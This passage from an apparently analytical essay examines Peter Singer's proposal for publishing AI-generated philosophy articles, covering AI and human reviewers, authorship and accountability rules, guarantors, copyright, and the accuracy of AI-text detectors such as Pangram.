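Contributors who test their drafts on AI reviewers before submitting would be harder to deal with. Someone with access to the same models as the journal can have them review a draft, revise it, and repeat this until they all recommend publication. This isn't dishonest, and it may well improve the article. But the editor can then learn very little from the AI reviewer's approval, because the contributor has already selected the version that wins it. Singer worries that someone could similarly submit many rewritten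 papers until one escapes detection, but he doesn't apply the thought to AI reviewers. A contributor can't easily test drafts on an unknown human referee, so that referee's approval should usually count for more.

Eli Alshanetsky argued on Daily Nous that, outside mathematics and a few similar fields, people can evaluate an answer only by comparing it with genuine alternatives, and that they will struggle if AI supplies all the alternatives too. A referee who reads an AI-generated article alongside an AI's list of objections may judge well between them but never think of an objection that both left out. This is a reason to have the human referee write a report before seeing the AI's.

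### Referees who use AI secretly

Singer's test works only if a human writes the human report, and editors can no longer assume this. In computer science, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* puts the share of almost fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 at 21%. The practice seems to have reached philosophy too. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* (2026) describes an American doctoral student who sent a paper to a well-known philosophy journal. The first referee gave detailed, fairly positive comments and suggested a substantial revision. The second recommended rejection, and the journal rejected the paper.

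Someone who later saw the student's reports thought the first one sounded like AI. The student then ran it through a couple of AI detectors, which rated it highly likely that a model had written all of it. Justice Everywhere's *Can Our Current Academic Model Go On in the Age of AI?* describes a similar case, in which a contributor's colleague received a report from a leading journal that the contributor and the colleague both judged to be AI-generated. Neither story proves that a particular referee used AI, and nobody knows how common the practice is in philosophy.

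Daily Nous objects to such reports partly because authors may not have agreed to let a referee share their manuscript with an AI company, which might train a model on it. Referees also agree to follow the publisher's rules when they accept the work, and some journals, such as the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, explicitly forbid the practice. Singer's proposal can meet these objections because a journal that openly used an AI reviewer could ask contributors for permission and choose a service that does not train on manuscripts.

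Referees' secret use of AI is a worse problem for the agreement between human and AI reviewers. An editor might commission one human review and one AI review, and receive two favourable reports that were both written by Claude. The editor would then wrongly believe that a human and an AI had agreed. A journal that adopted Singer's test would therefore have to watch its referees as closely as its contributors. It might also have to pay them, since an unpaid referee who is short of time has an obvious motive to have a model write the review.

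### When the reviewers disagree

Singer thinks an article should be published if human and AI reviewers agree that it is good enough. He doesn't say what should happen when they disagree, as they often will, and his condition doesn't imply that an article must be rejected without their agreement.

One way to fill the gap is to give each reviewer a veto. Using the figures above, and assuming the reviewers make mistakes independently, a veto would remove about nine-tenths of the bad articles that one reviewer would have accepted, and only about a fifth of the good ones. That seems worthwhile while good AI-generated articles are rare. But the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* doesn't give referees a veto over human-written articles. If its editors introduced one for AI-generated articles alone, they would be treating an article's origin as evidence of its quality, and Singer would have to acknowledge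 that.

The effect of a veto also depends heavily on which reviewer holds it. King and Worthington mention excessive leniency among the known worries about AI reviewers. If the journal's AI reviewer recommends almost everything, its approval means little and the human in effect decides alone, but its rare rejections would deserve careful attention. An unusually strict model's approvals would be more informative than its rejections.

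When the human and AI reviewers disagree, the editor would do better to ask what they disagree about. If the AI reports that a cited article does not exist, or that a quotation leaves out the word "not", the editor can check. If it raises an objection that the human reviewer missed, the editor can ask the human to respond. By Singer's own reasoning, the objection is as good or bad as it would be if a person had raised it. In both cases the editor uses the AI review as a list of things to check and doesn't need to count it as a vote.

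Suppose instead that the reviewers disagree about an article's importance. The AI calls it a major advance, and the human, a specialist, can't see why. Daniel Groll argued on Daily Nous that better philosophy papers are pointless if people can't appreciate them. If he is right, the human's verdict should usually prevail, even if the AI is the better philosopher. An article that no specialist can appreciate doesn't advance human understanding, which is what Singer wants journals to do. The editor might reasonably ask the contributor to explain the argument better and then send the article to another specialist.

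Human referees may also reject an article because they know or suspect that AI wrote it. On Daily Nous, Weinberg advised referees who suspect illicit AI use to stop work and write to the editor, partly because the suspicion may unfairly affect their judgment. For a similar reason, Eva and colleagues would let editors keep an article's origin from reviewers. Matt L wanted referees to know the origin so that they could decide how carefully to check the sources. A journal could meet most of his concern by having its staff or software check every reference before sending the article to referees without disclosing its origin.

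Even this wouldn't always work. The advice on Daily Nous followed a letter from an associate professor who was refereeing a paper. About 20 minutes in, the professor was completely convinced that AI had written most or all of it. The editor wasn't, so the professor wrote brief comments for the "author" and recommended rejection.

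## Who answers for an article and who gets credit

The quotation marks around "author" are appropriate here. When a journal prints a name under a title, readers assume that this person made the article, will answer for any errors, and deserves the credit if it is good. All of this is true of Ruth, who spent a year on her article about promises to the dead. Tom got the same article from a model with a one-line prompt. He could partly answer for it, but he didn't make it, and nobody has an obvious claim to the credit.

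Long before language models, a person could write a text without answering for it, or without getting credit for it. A speechwriter writes a speech that a minister answers for. Someone who writes for the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* under a pseudonym gets no credit for the article unless they reveal their identity. So if an AI cannot do one of these three things, we need a further argument to show what a journal should do about the other two.

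### The rule against AI authors

In February 2023, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, joined other organisations in stating that a paper cannot list an AI tool as an author (COPE, 2023). Its main reason was that a tool cannot take responsibility for the work. It added that AI tools have no legal standing, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements.

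The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes for medical journals, but philosophers who discuss AI authorship keep returning to its criteria. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must have

1. contributed substantially to the work's conception or design, or to its data;
2. drafted it or reviewed it critically;
3. approved the final version; and
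4. agreed to be accountable for all of it.

ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January. Singer remarks that standard-setters consider the matter settled, and links to 2026 guidance from CASRAI, a standards body for research information.

The ICMJE tells authors not to list AI "as an author or co-author". Singer's label "co-author with AI" conflicts with this rule even if the byline names only humans. The label "author, using AI-generated text" would avoid the conflict.

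The journal *Ethics* based its December 2025 policy on the same rule. According to the text on Daily Nous, authors must take full moral and legal responsibility for their assertions, arguments and the sources they cite or fail to cite. Since AI tools can't do this, the journal won't consider submissions that an AI "authored or co-authored". Authors may use some AI-generated content if they disclose which tools they used and how, but the editors may consider ideas less publishable if they did not originate with the author. The editors may also ban people who break the policy from submitting or reviewing.

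The Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal (KIEJ) is stricter. *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines* requires authors to confirm that generative AI contributed nothing to the content, style or citations of their manuscripts, and the journal may publicly retract an article if that turns out to be false. This would exclude the philosopher who wrote in Portuguese and had a model translate her article. She can answer for every claim in it, so accountability can't be the editors' only reason for the policy.

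### Why the rule does not settle what to publish

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) defend the rule for systems that can carry out research independently. They argue that such systems do not qualify for authorship because nobody can hold them morally responsible for what they contribute. They also refuse to call the systems scientists. They assign three duties to the humans who use them: to oversee the systems carefully, to disclose accurately what the systems contributed, and to answer questions and concerns from other scientists and the public.

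The argument is sound if being an author includes being morally responsible for the work. A model can answer for an article in the sense of explaining it, perhaps better than many professors could, and can admit and repair a gap that a critic finds. But it has no job or reputation to lose if it invented a source, and no one can summon it before a misconduct inquiry. Pennock allowed that this might change when he subtitled his earlier essay "Why my chatbot is not (yet) a coauthor".

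The accountability argument needs another premise to justify banning the text. If the premise is that journals should publish only articles that some human answers for, Tom's article may qualify, provided that he or somebody else answers for it. A stronger premise, that whoever answers for an article must also have written it, would exclude both Tom's article and Goldstein's. But the accountability argument doesn't support the stronger premise, because it explains only why somebody has to answer for an article, and a person can answer for words they didn't write.

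COPE and ICMJE take this for granted. COPE holds authors fully responsible for their manuscripts, "even those parts produced by an AI tool", and sets no limit on the size of those parts. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* followed the rule when it published Goldstein's article under his name alone.

The *Ethics* policy gives the rule and a refusal in one sentence, and the meaning of "authored" seems to change between them. If only someone who takes responsibility can author a paper, then no AI has ever authored one, and the refusal excludes only papers with a false byline. To exclude more, "authored" has to mean "written", but then the point about responsibility no longer explains the exclusion. Douglas Portmore, the journal's editor, asked readers on Daily Nous to interpret the policy charitably, as a set of principles about honesty, credit and confidentiality. Read that way, it may not be meant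 to settle how much of an article a model may write when its use is disclosed.

Martin Peterson raised a harder case in the same discussion, in which a philosopher needs an AI to check the validity of an argument too complex for any human to grasp, and lists the AI as a co-author. Portmore confirmed that *Ethics* could not publish such a paper. The philosopher could remove the AI from the byline and disclose its role, but would then take full responsibility for an argument they could not follow.

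### Do human authors meet the standard?

Neil Levy, a philosopher at Macquarie and Oxford, thinks the rule sets a higher standard for AI than journals set for people. In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, Levy (2024) takes COPE to require authors to be able to assert a paper's conclusions and stand behind them. Many co-authors in large scientific collaborations can't do this. A statistician may barely understand the hypothesis, and sometimes no one on the team understands how all the parts fit together. Levy cites Quill Kukla's observation that ghostwriters sometimes seem at least as able to take responsibility for a paper as its official authors.

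Levy sees three options. Journals could drop accountability as a condition of authorship, in which case some AIs may already be authors. They could enforce it strictly, which would demote many humans to what he calls "authorship-lite" and leave some important papers with no authors. Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution, which would still exclude AI and would change current practice least. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* recommends something similar, but adds that at least some authors must ensure that questions about any part of the work are investigated and resolved.

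Levy's point about scientists is convincing, but it doesn't help Tom much. In a large collaboration, somebody usually understands each part, even if nobody understands the whole. If each contributor to Tom's article answered only for their own part, Tom would answer for a one-line prompt and no one would answer for the other 9,000 words. Also, most philosophy papers have one or two authors, and it is reasonable to expect them to understand the whole paper.

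### Articles without an author

When the ICMJE criteria meet an article like Tom's, nobody passes.

| ICMJE criterion | Goldstein | Tom | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial contribution | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Drafting or critical review | Yes | Only if he reviews it critically | Yes |
| Approval of the final version | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accountability for all of it | Yes | He could agree to it | No |

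Goldstein meets all four criteria although Claude wrote most of his article, so the gap is narrower than it may seem. Pennock, in *AI and Responsible Authorship*, gives more weight to authorizing a text as a fair representation of the evidence than to authoring it, and Goldstein authorized his. The gap exists only when the human contributes very little, as Singer's corresponding agent does by definition.

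Ryan (2026), in *The author as reporter of research advancing AI output*, largely agrees with Singer that the point of research is to advance knowledge and understanding. But he thinks that a scholar who submits an AI-generated text and lists themselves as its author makes a false or very misleading claim, even if they disclose the source, because they didn't do the research. He proposes a new kind of article, the "Research-Discovery Report". The scholar would be the author of a report on what a model produced, and would submit the prompts, name the models, describe the method and check whatever is easy to check, including the references.

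This neatly makes the byline true, since Tom really would be the author of a report that a certain prompt, given to a certain model, produced a good argument about promises to the dead. But readers want the argument, so they would skip Tom's two paragraphs to read it, and it would still have no author. Ryan also expects that good prompts will often require a real understanding of the literature. Some prompts probably do now, but fewer will as models improve.

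Eva and colleagues suggest a byline that names everyone, such as "Bard via Laura and Bill", where Bard is the model and Laura and Bill are the humans who vouch for the paper. This byline is more informative than any of Singer's labels, but COPE and ICMJE would forbid it.

### Schuklenk's guarantor

Udo Schuklenk thinks authorless articles are a "pseudo-problem". He has edited *Bioethics* for a quarter of a century and reports that some people now send the journal two or three article-length manuscripts a week on a wide range of topics. Some acknowledge that an AI drafted the text, some don't, and some probably acknowledge only part of the AI's contribution.

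Like Singer, he begins with a journal's purpose, which he takes to be certifying that a manuscript makes a competent and original contribution. Reviewers judge whether the argument is sound and whether the evidence and the literature support its conclusions. Nobody asks them who wrote the sentences, and he thinks they couldn't tell, because detectors are unreliable and authors' own reports are impossible to verify. He concludes that editors should stop trying to find out.

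He argues that a journal does need a guarantor, an "identifiable, sanctionable human" who vouches for the article. Anyone who has reviewed, fact-checked and approved a heavily AI-drafted manuscript can do this. If the references turn out to be fabricated or the text plagiarised, the guarantor is accountable, whoever or whatever wrote the article. Schuklenk points out that Drummond Rennie of *JAMA* and his colleagues proposed accountable guarantors well before AI arrived. The practice is common enough that Levy's article, which argues that authorship doesn't require responsibility, ends with a note naming him as the guarantor solely responsible for its content.

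The proposal adds the checking that Singer's four roles leave out. It also fits ICMJE's division of labour better than one might expect, because ICMJE tells editors not to decide who qualifies as an author and says disputes should go to the institution where the authors did the work.

Levy considers a similarly modest reading of ICMJE's accountability criterion, which requires only that an author be able to set up procedures for checking the work. He rejects it because a research coordinator with no part in the research could do that. Levy is right that this doesn't make the coordinator an author, but Schuklenk can agree, since he never says that a guarantor has to be an author.

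Naming a guarantor does less to solve the problem of the byline. ICMJE notes that the medical database MEDLINE lists anyone named on the byline as an author. If Tom is named there as guarantor, databases and citations will list him as the article's author. A journal could leave the byline empty and print "Guarantor: Tom" elsewhere on the first page, but most citation software would probably not handle that correctly. In *Human slop, AI criticism, and schmauthorship*, Earp (2026) kept his own name on the byline of a post that Claude mostly produced, and explained that it stood for "something like editorship". A citation of the post would omit that explanation.

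The word "accurate" also has to mean something slightly different in philosophy. A medical author who misreports a dose should correct it, but no one should sanction a philosopher for arguing, perhaps mistakenly, that we can't wrong the dead. The guarantor of a philosophy article can reasonably vouch that the cited works exist, the quotations are exact, opponents would recognise their views as described, and the text isn't copied. Reviewers and readers should decide whether the argument succeeds.

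### Whether anyone enforces the warrant

A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports argued that disclosure pledges can't work, because peer review exists to admit strangers on the strength of their work and a stranger's pledge gives no assurance. A guarantor's warrant is supposed to be better than a pledge. An editor who knows nothing about Tom can still rely on him to some extent if he would lose something by lying, just as a landlord who distrusts a new tenant's word can accept her deposit.

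It isn't clear that an author who failed to disclose AI use would face any consequences. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, Kevin Munger (2026), a political scientist who edits a journal, describes three recent requests to review papers that he judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. Each journal required authors to disclose AI use, and in each case the disclosure was missing or incomplete. Munger told the editors, and all of them replied that they weren't going to do anything about it, with some saying that they couldn't. He had identified the papers by reading them, so the editors may have doubted him. But ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* allows journals to treat nondisclosure as misconduct in some circumstances, and these journals apparently did not investigate.

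Schuklenk would reply that fabricated references are much easier to prove than undisclosed AI use, so editors have less excuse for ignoring them. That is an advantage of his approach, but it works only if somebody looks up the references. And if a journal only publishes a correction when it finds fabricated ones, the next guarantor has little to fear.

### Pseudonyms and corresponding agents

Pseudonymous contributors to the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* would make poor guarantors, because nobody can impose professional consequences on someone known only by an email address. COPE's newer guidelines also advise journals to retract an article when they cannot verify its authorship or have serious concerns about accountability, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. COPE was mainly concerned with paper mills, which sell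 fake research papers, and probably wasn't thinking of philosophers who fear for their careers. Taken literally, though, the advice would cover a pseudonymous article whose author the editors had never identified.

Singer could turn this into an argument for his view. His journal already publishes articles that no identifiable person answers for, and relies on reviewers to judge them. If a human-written article doesn't need someone who vouches for it and can be sanctioned, an AI-generated one shouldn't need that either.

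A bad submission takes a pseudonymous author much more work than it takes someone using a language model. Someone who writes 10,000 words under a pseudonym has spent months on them. They may also want to protect the pseudonym's reputation, as "Shuichi Tezuka" presumably does after publishing more than one paper under it. Someone with a language model can open a new email account for each of fifty articles and abandon any that attract complaints. Months of work don't guarantee honesty, but they discourage people from submitting rubbish, and the editors lose that protection when a model does the writing.

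The journal could therefore ask for more from contributors of AI-generated articles than from other pseudonymous authors. It might require them to give their real names to the editors alone, or to a third party, such as a university librarian, who would release a name only if the article turned out to contain fabricated sources. Readers would still see a pseudonym. Some contributors would refuse, and the journal would lose their articles, perhaps including a few good ones on subjects that are dangerous to discuss. That loss seems acceptable, because someone who has only prompted a model gives up much less by withdrawing an article than someone who has spent a year writing one.

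A corresponding agent who gives a real name but doesn't understand the article presents the opposite problem. Such a person can accept the consequences of errors and confirm that each cited book exists. But checking whether the article misrepresents Kant, for example, requires understanding both Kant and the article. An agent who vouches for the article's account of Kant without understanding either is guessing, and punishing the agent afterwards won't help the readers who were misled.

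Resnik and colleagues would presumably reject this agent, who can disclose the model's contribution but can hardly oversee it or answer questions about it. ICMJE expects even a corresponding author, who mainly deals with the journal, to be available to respond to critiques after publication. The agent could forward each critique to the model and send back its reply. The replies might be better than many authors' own, but this arrangement depends on the company keeping the model in service, and no person would have decided that the replies were right.

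Requiring that someone always be able to defend an article in person would be too strict, because journals publish papers by philosophers who have died, after a colleague has prepared the manuscript. The colleague can vouch for the text and the references, and usually understands the subject well enough to notice a mistake. An editor could ask the same of whoever guarantees an AI-generated article. A corresponding agent who can't do this could find a philosopher who can, and the journal would print that person's name as guarantor.

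### Credit and ghostwriting

Schuklenk leaves credit to funders and hiring committees, which suits editors. But committees can investigate only what contributors and journals tell them, so someone still has to decide how to describe Tom's part honestly.

One approach is Kyle van Oosterum's principle that you may have a model do whatever you may have a human do. Weinberg reports that van Oosterum thinks this is consistent with the obvious truth that the author remains responsible, since a writer can't blame a published error on an assistant. Weinberg revised the principle, dropping "other things equal" and proposing that a writer may have an AI perform a writing task if and only if they may have a human perform it. He allowed that this version might have exceptions.

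Some tasks are permissible to give an AI but not a human. A professor who made a research assistant produce forty drafts of an introduction by morning would be exploiting the assistant, but nobody thinks it wrong to ask this of a model. The principle works better as a warning that a dishonest act is still dishonest when done with a machine's help.

Ghostwriting can be wrong for two reasons. A philosopher who publishes a paper that a hired graduate student wrote in secret deceives her readers, and she may also deprive the student of credit he has earned. Paying him and getting his consent may resolve the problem of credit, but she still deceives her readers. Readers of a film star's memoir expect a ghostwriter, so the star deceives hardly anyone, but readers of a philosophy journal assume that the named author wrote the paper. If a model writes the paper, no one is deprived of credit, on the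 usual assumption that a model has no interest in it. The philosopher still deceives her readers unless she discloses that a model wrote the paper.

The principle has a further problem when combined with the rule against AI authors. Suppose a graduate student had done for Goldstein what Claude did, writing most of the text and developing many of the arguments. Goldstein would have had to make the student a co-author, and a line in the acknowledgments would have been an insult. Weinberg's version implies that if it is wrong to treat a human contributor that way, it is wrong to treat an AI that way too. Since journals don't allow AI co-authors, the principle would have barred Goldstein from publishing the article at all. That can't be right, because the student has a claim to be named and the model doesn't. Van Oosterum's "other things equal" is worth keeping because it allows for this difference.

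The credit doesn't automatically go to Tom if the model has no claim to it. Someone who finds a lost manuscript in an attic deserves thanks for recognising what it was, and more if they spent a year checking it against other sources, but they didn't write it. Tom is in much the same position. Ryan expects some scholars to become especially skilled at getting good work out of models, and thinks they will deserve credit for that. He is probably right, as long as the credit is for that skill and not for writing philosophy.

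Some of the credit may also belong to people nobody has mentioned. According to the *Ethics* policy, an objection from ChatGPT may have come from an author whose work was in its training data, and citing ChatGPT for it could be like citing a colleague who had told you about an objection of Rawls's. On Daily Nous, Fritz Allhoff answered that humans can't always trace their ideas either, and that one can ask the model where an idea came from. Daniel Weltman doubted that its answer would be accurate. Allhoff is right about human authors, but one who has worked on promises for a year will recognise a borrowed argument more often than Tom will, so an AI-generated article needs a more careful search for earlier versions of its ideas.

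### Copyright

Copyright law has its own rules about who counts as an author. *Scientific Muse and Misuse* (2025) notes that Pamela Samuelson asked in the 1980s whether the author of a program's output was the user, the computer or the program's developer. A US federal appeals court has since ruled out the computer, holding in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The US Copyright Office concluded the same year that prompts alone generally don't make the user the author of what a model produces, although people can hold copyright in the passages they write themselves and in their creative changes to the rest.

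In the United States, Tom almost certainly has no copyright in his article. Goldstein could claim copyright in the sentences he wrote or substantially rewrote, but not in his thesis, because copyright protects the wording of an idea, not the idea itself.

This affects the licences that open-access journals use. Many publish under CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt an article for any purpose if they credit it and indicate any changes. The copyright owner can set these conditions because copying would otherwise require their permission. If nobody owns the copyright, no permission is needed and the conditions have no legal force. Anyone in the United States could reprint Tom's article without naming him or the journal. This might still be plagiarism, which is an academic offence whether or not the text is under copyright.

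The loss is small for a free journal funded by donations. False statements are a greater risk, because contributors may have to declare in a standard publishing agreement that they own the copyright, which Tom couldn't truthfully do. An article that nobody owns may also infringe someone else's copyright. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* warns that AI tools may reproduce copyright material without attribution, and makes the humans who use them responsible for obtaining permission. A journal that accepted Tom's article would do better to state which parts, if any, a human wrote, and apply the licence only to those.

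## Checking declarations with AI detectors

A journal relies on contributors to declare truthfully which parts of an article a human wrote. Singer would have editors compare each declaration with a detector's estimate, so his scheme depends on how often the detector makes mistakes and how easily a contributor can fool it.

### Why contributors understate their use of AI

Disclosing AI use puts an author at an immediate disadvantage. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, points out that the disclosure is permanent and follows the article through citations and career evaluations, while nobody knows at submission whether the article will matter. Authors lose little by disclosing AI use in a minor paper but may lose a lot by doing so in one that could make their career. Loi therefore expects authors to be least open about their most important work, but infers this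 from their incentives and did not measure it.

Authors can understate their use of AI without lying. Suppose a philosopher works out an argument over three weeks of conversation with a model and then rewrites every sentence. If asked whether the assistance was "substantial", she may decide that the word is too strong, remember the conversations as only preparation, or compare herself with people who accept whatever ChatGPT gives them. She may also write that she consulted AI tools during drafting, which is true but tells readers almost nothing. Times Higher Education's *Authors, reviewers and editors should not be left to endure AI anxiety* criticises the stock sentence "The author used AI for language editing" for the same reason. Singer's fixed list of roles would rule out vague sentences, but the philosopher would still have to choose between "author" and "co-author with AI", and any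 of her reasons for rejecting "substantial" could also lead her to choose "author".

Authors have reason to fear disclosing AI use. Reviewers who sign the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* decline to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. They are entitled to spend their unpaid time as they like, but a declaration of AI use makes it easy for them to refuse. In The Philosophers' Cocoon's *How reviewers think about (journal-permitted and) declared AI usage* (2025), a philosopher whose journal required authors to declare any use of AI asked anxiously what reviewers make of such declarations.

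The Peking University study that found 76 disclosures in some 75,000 papers also examined papers suspected of containing AI writing. Only one in 40 of those disclosed it, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026). Some of the suspicions may be wrong, but disclosure would be working well only if nearly all of them were wrong.

The three papers that Munger reported to editors fit this pattern because their disclosures were missing or incomplete. Some of the editors told him that their publishers had forbidden formal enforcement. He now thinks journals could plausibly run every article through Pangram in the short run. The three papers show that a rule nobody checks is easy to ignore, but they don't show how common the problem is, since one reader identified them by their style.

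### How a trained detector works

An AI detector estimates from the words alone whether a text is more like what models write or what people write. An editor can't check that estimate against a source, as they can when a plagiarism checker finds the text an author copied.

Noichl used the open-source detector MELD on philosophy papers and explains how it works. Both MELD and Pangram use a transformer, the kind of neural network on which language models run. MELD's developers took a network already trained on general text and trained it further on texts whose origin they knew. MELD splits a text into words or parts of words and represents each one as a list of numbers. The numbers depend on the surrounding words, so "justified" gets different numbers in an ethics paper than in a remark about margins. MELD then compares the numbers with reference points for human writing and for various families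 of AI models, and combines the results into a score. During training, the software adjusts the network and the reference points to make the scores more accurate.

The user still has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text counts as AI-generated. A higher threshold protects more human authors but lets more AI text through. The detector also doesn't explain its score. In Daily Nous' *AI Generated Content and Academic Journals* (2024), editors asked whether a journal should refuse an article just because a website put the likelihood of AI generation above, say, 90%, when nobody could verify the result. Detectors have become much more accurate since then, but an author whom Pangram wrongly flags still has no source text to compare the article with, as an author accused of copying would.

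### The test Singer relies on

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 human-written passages, all from before 2020. About half came from old novels, and the rest from news articles, blogs, résumés and reviews of restaurants and Amazon products. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart of similar content and length for every passage.

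One study tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, and an older open-source detector on human and AI passages. At a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI, OriginalityAI 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and the open-source detector 95%. Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them.

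Jabarian and Imas also calculated error rates at the thresholds that best separated human from AI passages in each genre. They then used StealthGPT, a humaniser, to rewrite every AI passage and ran the detectors again. The table's figures for missed passages are for whichever of the four models was hardest to detect.

| Genre | Average words | Human passages Pangram flagged | AI passages Pangram missed | Pangram missed after humaniser | GPTZero missed after humaniser |
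|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 967 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Résumés | 790 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 69% |
| News | 460 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 57% |
| Blogs | 199 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 59% |
| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 0.8% | 2% | 2% | 67% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 68% |

Pangram did best on the longest texts, which is encouraging for journals, although genre varied with length and may explain some of the difference. On passages of under 50 words, it flagged up to 2.5% of human-written ones as AI-generated and missed 22% of Claude Opus 4's news items.

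The thresholds in the table make the detectors look slightly better than they would in practice, because Jabarian and Imas chose them knowing which passages were human. An editor can't do that, so the results at the fixed threshold are a better guide. Even a detector that flagged none of the 1,992 human passages could have a true false positive rate of about 0.15%, or one in 670, though that would still be very good.

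Singer finds it difficult to see why the results wouldn't carry over to academic articles, but thinks this is worth checking. There is particular reason to check philosophy, because philosophers learn in graduate school to do three things that language models associate with AI writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked leading models to identify AI writing and explain their answers. The models treated hedged assertions as a sign of AI prose, separating easily confused concepts as a sign of GPT, and granting an opponent's point before answering it as a sign of Claude.

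### Academic prose, newer models and second-language writers

Later tests mostly support Singer's optimism. Desai and colleagues tested detectors on more than 36,000 documents, including academic writing, peer reviews and student essays. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the wholly AI-generated texts and flagged none of the 9,687 English texts written by humans. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, but they also found that general-purpose models such as Gemini 4 Carbon do about as well as Pangram, sometimes far more cheaply, which is unlikely to help the company's sales.

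Their documents averaged about 750 words, so studies of complete articles are more relevant to a journal. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* ran Pangram on articles from 13 major journals. It found almost no AI text in papers from 2021 to 2024, but at least one AI passage in 12.4% of those from 2025. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so nearly all the papers from 2021 and 2022 must be human-written, and the scarcity of flags in those years suggests that Pangram rarely mistakes academic prose for AI. But some biomedical researchers were surely using ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, so Pangram probably missed lighter uses.

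Law articles are closer to philosophy because most of them consist of argument. Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used* (2026) describes Julian Nyarko's check of top law reviews with Pangram, which found some sign of AI in nine of 273 articles from 2025. Even if all nine were mistakes, the false positive rate would be about 3%. Singer's journal could run a similar test on the ten articles in its first issue, which predates ChatGPT, for about $50 at Noichl's estimate of $5 per paper. Ten articles are too few to establish a low error rate, but even one flag would be informative, since it would probably be a false positive.

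Detectors also seem to have kept up with newer models, at least when nobody tries to hide the AI's involvement. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports a 2026 test in which Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai missed at most 0.7% of plain AI text. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19 of 495. But Pangram's record doesn't carry over to other detectors. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) found that none of the detectors they tested worked reliably across both different models and different kinds of text.

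The evidence about people who write in English as a second language is less direct. *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a study by Daniel Gross, Dror Shvadron and Hansen Zhang of nearly all recent American doctorates in science and engineering. They found no AI writing in dissertations from before 2023, but they found it in 29% of those from 2026, more often among students from non-English-speaking backgrounds. Many of these doctorates go to students from abroad, so a method that mistook second-language English for AI should have flagged many dissertations from before 2023. It flagged none, which is reassuring, although the researchers worked mainly from abstracts, and philosophers write differently. But even a perfect detector would flag second-language writers more often if they use AI more, so a rule that treats every flag as suspicious would affect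 them most.

### Edited text and borrowed ideas

The low error rates are for texts that are wholly human or wholly AI. Singer's editors would also have to tell an author from a "co-author with AI", and there is hardly a right answer against which to test a detector on that distinction. Geng and Poibeau (2025) point out in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* that researchers have no consistent definition of what they are trying to detect. Desai and colleagues ran into this problem with Pangram, which labels a text AI-assisted only once the editing exceeds a threshold. Their benchmarks count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, and the lightest edits in one of them changed a median of only 2% of the words. Because of this mismatch, Desai and colleagues gave Pangram no score for human ideas in AI prose, the category that includes both Goldstein's thesis in Claude's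 sentences and the Portuguese philosopher's translated article.

Pangram analyses only the prose, but some AI models may now be able to detect ideas borrowed from AI. Desai and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise AI ideas in stories that people had written in their own words. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right 98% of the time, and other leading commercial models were right between 30% and 80% of the time. These results cast doubt on Loi's June 2026 claim that AI-assisted argument development "leaves no forensic trace".

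If this worked for philosophy, an editor could detect an article whose human author had taken every argument from a model. The result probably doesn't apply directly to philosophy, because AI stories tend to have stock plots and explicit morals. A good objection to a theory of promises has no comparable sign that it came from a model, and Ruth might have thought of it herself.

### How much a flag proves

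An editor who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is that the paper is really AI-generated. This depends on how common AI-generated papers are as well as on the detector. If *p* is the share of submissions that are AI-generated, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged paper is AI-generated is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 submissions, of which 120 are AI-generated, and its detector flags 95% of those, or 114. If it also flags 1% of the 880 human-written papers, there are about 9 false flags, and 93% of the flagged papers are AI-generated. If it flags 5% of the human-written papers, there are 44 false flags, and only 72% of the flagged papers are AI-generated. If the false positive rate is one in 10,000, as Pangram claims for its own detector, the share is more than 99.9%. These inputs are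 illustrative. The 12% share of AI-generated submissions is borrowed from Noichl's estimate for published papers with any AI assistance, and a journal's actual share could be very different.

Suppose that under Singer's scheme, 90 of the 120 contributors of AI-generated papers declare their role. The editors then need to check the 910 people who claim to be authors, of whom 30 are lying. The detector still catches 95% of the liars and flags the same number of innocent people. With a 1% false positive rate, 76% of the people flagged are lying, and with a 5% rate only 39% are. So the more honest contributors are, the more likely a flagged author is to be telling the truth.

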